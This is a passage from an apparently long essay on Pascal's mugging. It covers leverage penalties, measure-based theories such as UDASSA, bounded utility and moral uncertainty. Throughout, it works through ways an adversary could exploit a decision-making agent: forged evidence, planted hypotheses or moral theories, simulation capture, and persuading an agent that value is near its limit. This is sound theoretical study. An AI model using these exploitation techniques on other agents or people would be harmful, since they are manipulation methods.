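A mugger might meet this demand for evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, an agent refuses to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) because it thinks the chance of having so much influence is one in a googolplex. A hole then opens in the sky, showing a giant image of the mugger at a keyboard, and people in the next street start screaming.

The agent still refuses because, like the dogmatic agent, it has a prior so low that no evidence a brain could take in would overcome it. It accepts that the mugger runs our world as a simulation but remains certain that he is lying about the lives. Yudkowsky calls this agent Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

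Hanson's version of the penalty starts from the same tiny credence but leads to a different choice, because the agent multiplies its credence by the stakes instead of dismissing anything so improbable. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth. For a promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives, the agent's credence rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, this gives an expected gain of a billion lives, so the agent pays. It would attach exactly the same importance to a promise of 3↑↑↑4 lives. (Yudkowsky leaves out the complexity penalty here, which would reduce the billion.)

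Hanson's penalty also doesn't stop people from believing that they have great influence on an ordinary astronomical scale. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe could eventually hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of those humans at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. If we take our experiences at face value, looking around a room is enough, because hardly anyone else in the history of the universe would see such a room. The penalty requires only that an agent's experiences be as rare as the influence it claims. No human experience could be as rare as one in 3↑↑↑3, and in a world that large, far more people would hallucinate the mugger's display than see a real one.

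Yudkowsky is still uneasy about an agent that hands over five dollars while thinking the chance of doing any good is about 10⁹ in 3↑↑↑3. If the sky really opened, he would pay, ask to make more requests, and conclude that he had been wrong to give the story such a low prior, rather than simply update that prior on the evidence. He reasons that a well-calibrated agent should almost never see strong evidence for something it gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so when it does, a mistaken prior is a better explanation than an extraordinary coincidence.

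The mugger in the dialogue argues that if Yudkowsky would take the story seriously after seeing the hole, he should already give it at least the probability of seeing such a hole and then believing the story, which is far more than 1/3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger must actually show him the evidence, because an agent with limited computing power does not know everything its assumptions imply. Such an agent might give a theorem a probability of 50% until someone shows it a lemma that makes the theorem obvious, and then give it 91%.

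### Credences that nobody seems to have

Alex Mennen argued on LessWrong in December 2017 that this answer fails and that leverage penalties do not explain why people refuse the mugger. Suppose that, after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, an outsider will win tomorrow's race. Most people would become more willing to bet on the outsider. An agent with a leverage penalty would not, because it would still be almost certain that the mugger is lying about the lives. People who would change their bets therefore have a credence in the mugger's claim far above 1/3↑↑↑3 once they have seen the evidence.

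Mennen then argues that they did not have such credences beforehand either. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance of seeing the sky open in this way and would then give the mugger's story a probability of one in 1,000. To be consistent, that person must already give the story a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. In the theorem example, thinking about the lemma is enough to change the agent's mind. Yudkowsky would need to explain why thinking about the hole in the sky is not enough. Limited computing power does not explain this, since he has already worked out how he would react.

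Mennen also argues that the leverage penalty does not apply to an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent. A Matrix Lord visits one of them, offers no evidence, and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay. The agent chooses a policy before it knows whether anyone will approach it, and every copy follows the same policy. The policy determines what happens to the other copies whichever one the Matrix Lord visits, so no copy has to be improbably lucky for the policy to have this effect.

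Readers objected that the agent must also consider a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies in which every mugger is a fraud. If frauds approach one copy in 10 billion, a policy of paying costs 3↑↑↑3/10¹⁰ copies five dollars each, and this world is far more probable than the one with the Matrix Lord. Mennen accepted this in a follow-up but added a world with (3↑↑↑3)² copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 honest Matrix Lords each control 3↑↑↑3 lives. An opponent can answer with a world of that size containing only frauds, and the exchange can go on forever, with the recommendation changing at every step. Hanson's argument limits the share of people who have great influence, but not the total number of people. If utility grows in proportion to that number and its expected value is infinite, there is still no answer about whether to pay.

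The penalty also depends on how an agent should reason about its own place in the world, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent treats itself as a random member of whichever world exists, so a world with one influential person among n gets a penalty of 1/n. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent also favours worlds in proportion to how many people they contain, and this factor of n cancels the penalty. Mennen argues that an agent that cares about everyone's total welfare should bet as if the self-indication assumption were true, just as Sleeping Beauty should bet at a thirder's odds if she wants the largest total winnings.

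The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to both Yudkowsky and Mennen, says he would refuse the mugger at first, even though his credence in the story is far higher than one in a googolplex. He argues that paying for large claims without evidence gives other people a reason to make them, just as muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. He would pay once the mugger had opened the sky, because anyone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than lying.

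Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty a crude hack but thinks it combines two good rules. An agent should not reward people for naming larger numbers, and it should use Bayes' rule to discount apparent influence, usually heavily. Numbers the agent can check should still affect its choice, so saving 20,000 birds can matter much more than saving 2,000.

A commenter objected that Mowshowitz's reasons all concern the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs the harm from any number of frauds. Mowshowitz answered that similar agents in other worlds face similar choices, so a policy of refusing matters there too. He also said he could start with a credence so low that offers without evidence add little to his expected gains. This second answer is close to the penalty he was trying to replace.

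### Physics, long lives and forged evidence

The Muggle in Yudkowsky's story works at a physics institute. A few days after the mugging, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computers and create around a googolplex people. Everyone alive today would then have some influence over whether those people exist. The Muggle thinks such influence is too improbable to believe, so it rejects the equations.

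Hanson's version of the penalty avoids only part of this problem. Suppose that 100 extra bits are enough to add an exception to the equations, so that dark energy behaves as they predict but no computer can ever run on it. The telescope data fit the original and modified theories equally well. The exception reduces the modified theory's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the leverage penalty reduces the original theory's weight by a factor of a googolplex. The agent therefore becomes practically certain that attempts to build such a computer will fail. It could reach a similar conclusion by deciding that humanity will soon die out or that its own world is a simulation. Its credence in the original theory is still about 10³⁰ in a googolplex, so it acts as though 10³⁰ lives were at stake. That choice may be sensible, but the agent's confidence that the computer will fail has no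 basis in engineering.

A mugger can also avoid the penalty with a threat that doesn't involve a large number of people. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that he might threaten to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. The argument about deciders doesn't apply in this case, because there is no large number of people to count. Counting physical events would help if such intense suffering required at least 3↑↑↑3 of them, but not if the agent assigned that much disutility to one short experience.

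Another commenter imagined a kidnapper who gives the victim an immortality drug and threatens to keep them tied up in a spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years. Only one person suffers, so a penalty based on the number of people does not apply. A defender of the penalty could count moments instead of people, since only a few moments in such a life could decide what happens in the rest. Every agent would then have to treat its present moment as a random draw from all moments, including those in its own life.

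The penalty should also apply to bystanders, because standing next to someone with the power to save 3↑↑↑3 lives is nearly as rare as having that power. If the penalty applied only to the person with the power, people watching from across the street could believe the mugger while his victim, with the same evidence, could not. They might try to step in and pay, but they would stop believing the mugger as soon as they could.

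Forged evidence is a more practical problem. The claimed number cancels out, so the mugger's influence depends on q × R, and he can try to raise R by forging evidence. If the agent knows about forgery and thinks that one in a million false muggers could produce a convincing hole in the sky, R cannot exceed a million. But if it has never thought of the trick and gives a false mugger only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of succeeding, R could be as high as 10³⁰. Without the complexity penalty, the forger would then gain as much influence as if 10³⁰ lives were certainly at stake. To resist forgery, the agent must estimate the probability of deceptions it has never seen, and its estimate can easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

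The leverage penalty can also weaken the defence against simulations that take little compute. Suppose an agent gives equal prior credence to two worlds. In the first, the agent is in base reality and its choice affects a trillion people by one util each. The second contains only a million simulated copies of the agent, apart from a few simulators, and each copy's choice has stakes of one util. The total stakes are a trillion utils in the first world and a million in the second, so weighting by stakes alone favours base reality. But under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being the decider is about one in a trillion in the first world and almost 1 in the second. Multiplying this chance by the stakes of a single choice gives 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1 for the first world and 1 × 1 = 1 for the second, which removes base reality's advantage. This does not happen if the simulations are inside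 the same universe as the real agent, because they then share the same population and the penalty applies equally to both.

### Sharing out a finite measure

Yudkowsky also asked what reality would have to be like for a combined penalty on leverage and complexity to be correct. His tentative answer was that every world a program could describe exists, but some exist more than others. How much a world exists depends on its share of "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something he did not claim to understand. Worlds with shorter programs get larger shares, and each world's share is divided among the events inside it. In a world with 3↑↑↑3 events, each event would get 1/3↑↑↑3 of the world's share.

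A theory called UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-sampling assumption") develops this idea into a measure over worlds and the moments within them. It applies the universal prior's preference for short programs to both. A world whose laws and starting conditions take N bits to describe gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴺ, and a moment whose location in that world takes k bits to describe gets about 2⁻ᵏ of that weight. If a world takes 300 bits and a moment in it takes another 200, the moment's measure is about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

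The second step is necessary because weights on worlds do not limit how much each world contains. Suppose that for every N, some world with an N-bit description has more than 2ᴺ planets. With a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, each such world adds more than one planet to the weighted total, so the total is infinite. Dividing each world's weight equally among its moments would solve this for finite worlds, but it is impossible in a world with infinitely many moments. Shares based on description length can add up to a finite total in both finite and infinite worlds.

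In the middle post of his May 2026 sequence, Matolcsi uses this to answer a mugger who offers to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people for five dollars, which Matolcsi could instead spend on an ice cream. He estimates that his situation and closely related ones where similar people make the same choice together contain a small but not entirely negligible fraction of all measure. No outcome can have more than the whole measure, so none can be 3↑↑↑3 times as good as the ice cream.

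Suppose, for example, that those situations have a combined measure of 10⁻⁵⁰. If every moment of happiness is worth the same per unit of measure, then filling all of reality with happiness would be only 10⁵⁰ times as good as eating the ice cream. Because this answer measures moments, it covers a single long life as well as a large population. It still needs a limit on how good or bad one moment can be. Otherwise, the mugger could go back to threatening suffering with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3.

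The mugger could also claim that the agent's measure is really 1/3↑↑↑3 and that the people he controls have nearly all the rest. Mennen considered this reply in the follow-up. An agent that expects its own measure to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can refuse as long as its credence in the mugger's claim is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because the most it could gain is the whole measure. This condition is much easier to meet than a credence below 1/3↑↑↑3, but the agent still needs a reason to be that confident the claim is false.

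Matolcsi does not work through offers smaller than 3↑↑↑3, though he thinks UDASSA gives normal answers for them too. The limit on total measure does not settle these cases. If the limit were 10⁵⁰ ice creams, a mugger could still offer something worth 10⁴⁰, and at a credence of 10⁻²⁰ the agent's expected gain would be 10²⁰ ice creams. Bostrom's mugger had to offer only 10¹⁸ happy days to get Pascal's wallet. Yudkowsky responds to an offer of that size by simply saying that the chance of a random stranger being a Matrix Lord is below one in 10¹⁸.

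UDASSA can help with some moderate offers because people who share a location share its measure, just as Adversaria's trillion simulations share their world's weight. Creating more people in the same simulation may therefore add nothing to the total. The mugger would do better to offer fewer people who are easier to locate.

### Obelisks and written worlds

If easily described moments have more measure, civilisations have a reason to make their own moments easier to describe. Matolcsi illustrates this with a race to build golden obelisks. Specifying one civilisation among many usually takes many bits, but the one with the largest golden obelisk takes fewer. Its inhabitants could hold a party around the obelisk and give their happiness a large share of the universe's measure. Other civilisations would respond by building larger obelisks, and all of them would end up spending enormous resources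 competing for the same total measure.

Matolcsi says the obelisks are a joke, but he thinks civilisations that took UDASSA seriously would really compete in this way. They might run a simple calculation that takes a great deal of computing power, such as finding distant digits of pi, to make their location easier to specify. Agreements could limit the competition, though he expects some civilisations to break them.

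In another of Matolcsi's examples, people design a universe with unlimited time and resources and add uploaded copies of their brains to its program. The program is so long that the universe it describes has almost no measure. They print the program and spread copies across the galaxies until it is the most common text in the universe. The invented universe then has a short description: take our simple laws of physics, find the most common text, and run it as a program. This gives the invented universe a great deal of measure, even though nobody ever runs the program.

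In the comments, Matolcsi considered a prior that also penalises programs for running time. He thought it would make little difference, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the time. Someone who lived when the universe was half its present age would have a one-bit advantage, which a larger obelisk could easily outweigh. Another commenter replied that finding the largest obelisk or the most common text might take an extremely long time.

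These examples matter for manipulation because they show that an adversary could easily change how much something counts. A mugger who could not create 3↑↑↑3 people might offer to carve the program for a happy world on a conspicuous monument. An agent that accepted UDASSA without exceptions would have to take this offer seriously, even though the carving would make no one in the agent's own world happier. The benefit could not exceed the total measure, but it could easily be worth more than five dollars.

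### Measure as a choice

Matolcsi also doubts that reality fluid exists. If the other side of a room had much less of it, nobody who walked across would notice. Even if it did exist, people could still decide which worlds to care about. These doubts led him to treat the weights as a matter of how much one cares about each world. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, holds a similar view but gives more weight to mathematically simple worlds. Matolcsi sees no reason to make simplicity so fundamental. He could instead rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on.

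The last post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, replaces the single measure with a collection of them. Matolcsi calls the approach OSAC, for "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". Each person chooses several measures, which are ways of spreading concern over worlds and moments, and gives each a weight. One measure might cover all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years after the Big Bang. If its weight is 2%, filling all of it with joy would achieve 2% of everything the person wants, and filling an extra thousandth of it would add 0.002%. If astronomers found that space contained a hundred times as many stars as expected, the measure would still count for 2%.

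Under this approach, a mugger cannot gain more influence than the weight of the distributions in which his story matters, even if he offers an infinite reward. Matolcsi adds a "no shenanigans" clause, under which he does not care more about a civilisation because it has built an obelisk, or about a world because someone has plastered its program across the galaxies. He admits that this is not mathematically elegant but thinks moral theories need not be.

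Matolcsi's treatment of religion shows how he would judge a hypothesis that comes with instructions. Most supernatural hypotheses have little effect on his choices because he has no idea what they would require. Religions could solve this problem with prophets and holy books, much as the mugger names a price. But he divides their influence by about 100, because it would be very specific behaviour for a god to send prophets while otherwise making the world look as if simple physical laws governed it. He reduces it further because most religions ignore the far future and many of the things he values, and so reaches his figure of one part in 10,000.

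Reports of miracles hardly change this figure. A god who wanted to give occasional signs but remain partly hidden would produce only slightly stranger events than Matolcsi expects if there were no god, so R in the leverage penalty's formula is close to 1. This offers some protection against forged evidence, but only for hypotheses that predict much the same observations as their rivals, so a mugger who opens the sky on request would be harder to dismiss.

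Matolcsi worries that he could adjust the weights in any problem until he got the answer he wanted. One commenter also noted that the limit on each distribution does not depend on treating measure as a choice. Someone could accept the limits and still think there is a fact about how real each world is. The limits also do not settle whether to pay a particular mugger. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one in a billion to worlds where strangers have magic powers, and five dollars could otherwise achieve 10⁻³⁰ of everything it wants. If paying had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing all the value in those worlds, the expected gain would be 10⁻²¹, a billion times what the five dollars could otherwise achieve.

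## Putting a limit on utility

An agent can limit how much any outcome counts, instead of lowering its credence in very large claims as a leverage penalty does. If its utility is bounded, every outcome's utility lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, so a mugger cannot offer or threaten more than the difference between them. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest way to avoid undefined expected utilities, and Mennen prefers bounded utility to a leverage penalty.

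### The smallest credence that can move the agent

Suppose an agent's utility always lies between −M and M. No hypothesis can then have stakes above 2M, the distance from the worst possible outcome to the best. Let p be the agent's credence in a planted hypothesis, and let c be the expected cost of complying, added up over all the other hypotheses. The most the agent can expect to gain by complying is

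p × 2M − c

so it refuses whenever p is below c/(2M). Once the mugger's number is large enough to cover the whole range, a larger one adds nothing.

In Bostrom's dialogue, the wallet is worth one happy day, or one util, and Pascal's credence that the mugger can and will keep any promise is 10⁻¹⁶. Whether a bound on utility keeps Pascal from handing over the wallet depends on how high he sets the bound.

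| M, in happy days | Credence needed, c/(2M) | Most that a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ utils | Pascal refuses |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.2 utils | Pascal refuses |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 200 utils | Pascal may pay |

A limit of a million happy days equals about 2,700 years of happiness. With that limit, the mugger would need evidence that raised Pascal's credence by a factor of five billion.

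Any hypothesis above the threshold can still put the whole range of utility at stake. If M is a million, a forger who raises the agent's credence to one in a thousand can make compliance worth up to 2,000 utils. The threshold is proportional to what the agent is asked to give up, so a mugger who asks for a thousandth of a util needs only a thousandth of the credence required to get one util. If several planted hypotheses favour the same action, the agent is protected only if their combined credence stays below the threshold.

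The limit can be gradual. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) uses the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which hardly changes small values but levels off at 100 and −100. A value of 10 becomes 9.97, a value of 100 becomes about 76, and both 1,000 and 1,000,000 become almost exactly 100.

### The devil's trades

Bounding utility also has drawbacks, and an agent cannot avoid them just by choosing another decision theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and reduces the probability by 0.1%.

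| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks good, but a person who accepts all 50,000 gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

There are three ways to respond. The first is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A fanatical agent holds that for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some large enough finite payoff at that probability is better. The second is timidity. A timid agent reaches a point where no increase in the payoff makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability. The third is intransitive preferences, such as preferring each ticket to the one before it but not the last ticket to the first.

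These are the only options. If an agent is not timid, then for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability and a much larger payoff. A finite number of such steps can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive number. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. This proof does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

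Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitive preferences, but an adversary could easily exploit some of them. If the agent prefers each ticket to the one before and also prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge a small fee for every swap until the agent holds the first ticket again, with less money than it started with.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, timidity means having an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of x happy years is x/(x + 1,000), which approaches a limit of 1 and reaches half of it at 1,000 years. This agent accepts the first six trades and then holds a ticket that gives it a probability of about 0.994 of getting a million years. Since a million years has a utility of 0.999001, the ticket's expected utility is 0.999001 times that probability. The next trade would multiply the probability by 0.999, so the new ticket's expected utility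 would be at most 0.999 times the current probability. The agent therefore refuses the trade, even if the devil offers 3↑↑↑3 years.

Ordinary caution about risk can't replace a bound on utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent might square the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the utility. A one-in-a-million chance then counts as one in a trillion. If utility is unbounded, the mugger can offset this by promising a payoff the agent values a million times more.

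Yudkowsky had described the same problem years earlier, building on an argument by Wei Dai. In LessWrong's *Lifespan Dilemma*, an agent can choose to live, with high probability, for about 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ years, or accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living unimaginably longer. The first option seems better when the two are compared directly. But a long series of small steps leads from the first to the second, each adding an enormous amount of life for a tiny extra risk of death. According to the entry, anyone who rejects the second option seems to need either a bounded utility function or an alternative to expected utility. By Beckstead and Thomas's proof, that alternative would have to be timid or intransitive.

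The dilemma differs from Pascal's mugging because the agent knows the probabilities. A leverage penalty or a sceptical prior can make the agent doubt a stranger, but neither helps if each of the devil's tickets really works 99.9% as often as the one before it.

### What a timid agent passes up

Refusing the seventh trade may seem reasonable to someone who already has a very good chance of living a million years. But timidity has similar effects when the good outcome is unlikely to begin with. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can modify the machine to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. A further modification changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it malfunctions.

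Each modification makes it 99% likely that a winning ticket will save ten times as many people, and in the worst case one more person dies. Together, the modifications replace a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people with a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. An agent too timid to accept that exchange must reject at least one of them.

The loss can be even smaller. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years bring utility close enough to its limit, the agent chooses the first bet, because the extra second of misery counts for more than the extra years.

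Near the limit on its utility, an agent also stops distinguishing between different stakes. Baker imagines someone with 49% credence in a moral theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 51% credence in another theory on which the other option is better by 10,000. The function 100 × tanh(x/100) turns both numbers into 100, so the agent follows the theory it considers more probable. Acting on the most probable hypothesis makes an agent vulnerable to simulations that take few resources to run.

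In the earlier example of simulation capture, a choice worth 10¹² in base reality easily outweighed choices worth 1 in each of a million copies. Now suppose the agent limits the utility of what its choice achieves in each situation to between −1,000 and 1,000. Base reality can then contribute at most 2,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.002, while the copies still contribute about 1, so the agent does what the simulators want.

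The limit must therefore be low enough to resist muggers and high enough to resist simulators. If the agent's credence in the mugger's story is 10⁻¹⁶ and the wallet is worth 1, M must be below 5 × 10¹⁵. If its credence in base reality is 10⁻⁶ and each copy has stakes of 1, M must be above 5 × 10⁵. Many values satisfy both conditions. But if simulators ran enough copies to push the agent's credence in base reality below 10⁻¹⁶, no value of M would protect the agent from both attacks.

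### Value that already exists

A bound on the total value of the world makes an agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose the agent's utility is T/(T + 10¹⁰), where T is the number of good lives in the universe. If there are 10¹⁰ such lives, adding a million more raises its utility by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If distant galaxies already contain 10²⁰ good lives, adding a million raises it by only 10⁻²⁴. Beckstead and Thomas object that improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not become trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

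If the agent is certain about those galaxies, this may not change much, since all small benefits shrink in proportion and their ranking stays the same. Problems arise when it is uncertain. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good but inconclusive evidence that life was also excellent in the past. According to an unlikely conspiracy theory, an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible history. The citizens can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone if the records are accurate, or one that gives a similar benefit to a few people if the theory is true. A bounded agent may choose the second policy, because extra benefits add little utility in a world already close to the maximum.

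An adversary could plant such a theory on purpose. Suppose the agent is almost certain that the universe contains 10²⁰ good lives, and someone persuades it to give a one-in-a-billion credence to the true number being only 10¹⁰. Adding one life if the lower number is correct has an expected utility of about 10⁻⁹ × 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Adding a million lives if the higher number is correct has an expected utility of about 10⁻²⁴, which is 25,000 times less. The planted hypothesis determines the choice even though it involves no enormous payoff, because an extra life adds much more utility when there are fewer lives already.

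Persuading an agent that its utility is near the maximum also makes it easier to threaten. Suppose a mugger demands something that would end a million lives and threatens otherwise to destroy everything of value. In a universe with 10¹⁰ good lives, the threatened destruction would lower utility by half a unit and complying would lower it by 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the agent refuses if its credence in the threat is below one in 20,000. In a universe with 10²⁰ good lives, the destruction would lower utility by almost a whole unit and complying would lower it by only 10⁻²⁴, so a credence just above 10⁻²⁴ is enough to make the agent comply.

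This attack is less powerful than it looks from these figures, because c is an average over everything the agent believes. If the agent has even a 1% credence that the distant lives do not exist, c is still about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the credence the mugger needs falls by a factor of only about 200. To get the full effect, the adversary must make the agent nearly certain that the distant lives exist, which requires a successful probability attack.

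An agent near the minimum has the opposite weakness. Further harm barely lowers its utility, so an adversary who convinces it that the world is already about as bad as possible can get it to tolerate almost anything. It may also take reckless gambles, since it has little left to lose. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit particularly hard to accept, because extra years of misery do not seem to matter less and less. But an agent with only an upper limit would have no defence against a threat like the one Yudkowsky's mugger made.

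One remedy is to limit the utility of the difference the agent makes, so that distant galaxies don't affect the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas mention separate objections to this idea that they think apply to timid views in general. Another remedy is to count value as a share of something finite, as Matolcsi does with his measures over worlds, so that existing value doesn't make new value less important. This works only if what the agent cares about comes as a share of a fixed total.

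### Planting a moral theory

An agent with a bounded utility function may still doubt that the function is the right one. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty if the doubt is about which moral theory is true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have developed in most detail a prominent proposal to treat moral theories like any other hypotheses. The agent multiplies its credence in each theory by how strongly the theory favours an option, and adds up the results. This weights moral theories by their stakes, so a mugger can exploit the agent by planting a moral theory.

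In Baker's example, an agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which gives option A a score of 10 and option B a score of 5. It has a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, which gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 for A and 15 for B, so the agent chooses B even though it is almost certain that A is better.

Limiting utility within the theories the agent believes does not help if it has any credence in one without a limit. Beckstead and Thomas prove this from three assumptions. Each theory ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and so does the agent. The agent also never goes against a unanimous verdict: if every theory it takes seriously ranks one option at least as high as another, and at least one ranks it higher, the agent prefers that option. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility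 function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum is unbounded if any one of the functions on the right is. For example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to a bounded theory and 0.001 to a theory on which every life saved counts equally. A mugger who could rob someone certain of the second theory only has to make his offer about 1,000 times larger to rob this agent.

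It is hard to give unbounded theories zero credence. Total utilitarianism, for instance, holds that every additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that any credence in such theories therefore leads to fanaticism.

A moral theory can also be easier to plant than a story about magic powers. Any theory has an amplified version in which the same acts are right but all the stakes are multiplied by some huge number. Baker points out that the amplified version is as simple as the original and explains just as much, so the usual grounds for rejecting the mugger's story do not apply. However, someone else can amplify a rival theory by the same factor. The result then depends on which amplified theory the agent finds more credible, much as the original mugging depends on whether paying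 is more likely to save lives than to end them.

The agent could apply a limit after comparing the theories. If it applies 100 × tanh(x/100) to the scores in Baker's example, the expected utilities become about 9.97 for A and 5 for B, so it chooses A. But it may also be uncertain whether to use this limit. If it settles that question by stakes-weighting too, the unlimited rule again has far more at stake, and its advantage grows as the fanatical theory's stakes increase. There is no accepted method for making decisions at this level, so Baker does not conclude that the agent must follow the unlimited rule. A defender of the limit could hold that there is one correct decision theory and that people should follow it even if they doubt it.

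Other approaches to moral uncertainty avoid fanaticism but have drawbacks. One is to rescale the theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence, regardless of their stakes. This stops amplified theories from gaining influence, but it also ignores real differences in importance. Baker's example is someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion that recommends taking it easy. Rescaling gives the Dudeist case for going bowling as much influence as Singer's case for saving lives.

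Another approach, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. It resists theories with exaggerated stakes, but an adversary only needs to make a theory slightly more credible than its rivals to gain complete control. In a third approach, delegates for each theory bargain over what to do in an imaginary parliament. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may count against using expected utility for moral uncertainty rather than in favour of fanaticism.

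### Does coherence require a limit?

The best argument for a bound is that agents without one can choose badly by their own standards. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives the example of Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Someone in another town offers to swap her ticket for one to a separate game of the same kind, plus $100. The trip costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

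Lin would have turned back whatever the result, because every possible prize is finite. She could have foreseen this and saved the $50 by staying at home. In another version, someone will tell her how her own ticket turned out unless she pays $50. She pays because she knows that any result would lead her to make a trade that she now considers bad. An adversary who knew her preferences could make money from either mistake.

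Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option whichever answer to a question it learned, it should prefer that option now, even if the list of possible answers is infinite. Savage's principle covers finite lists, and many decision theorists accept it because agents that violate it make mistakes like Lin's. Russell and Isaacs argue that the same reasons apply to infinite lists. They prove that an agent obeying the extended principle cannot consider each prospect in an endless series at least twice as good as the last. Every agent with a bounded utility function meets this condition.

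However, this argument does not justify the kind of limit that stops a mugger. A bound of 10¹⁰⁰ utils is as coherent as a bound of a million, and it gives a mugger far more room to exploit the agent. The principle also allows some infinite differences in value. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. Her preferences are coherent, but she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. A stranger who claimed to have aquarium tickets could exploit her as easily as Pascal's mugger exploits an agent with unbounded utility.

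Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their conclusion and admit that they are not sure what to think. They quote Vann McGee's objection that a bounded agent must prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness that start far enough in the future. They also discuss a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, yet they conflict with the extended principle.

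Others reject the demand for a limit. *Utility need not be bounded* compares the problem to calculus, where some functions have no integral over the whole number line. Nobody concludes from this that the real numbers are bounded, so gambles without an expected utility may be no reason to bound utility. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly treats the St Petersburg paradoxes as a mathematical oddity that affects many views, and finds the consequences of bounded utility worse. In the discussion under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano quoted an older comment whose writer said that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and loved life "without limit or upper bound". On this view, an agent that adopts a bound to protect itself from muggers has changed what it wants in order to make its decisions easier.

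But an agent that rejects the bound must accept fanaticism. A fanatical agent prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff to any sure finite good, so it must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine fanatical descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These people could build a utopia, but as long as any doubt remained, they would probably spend almost everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value.

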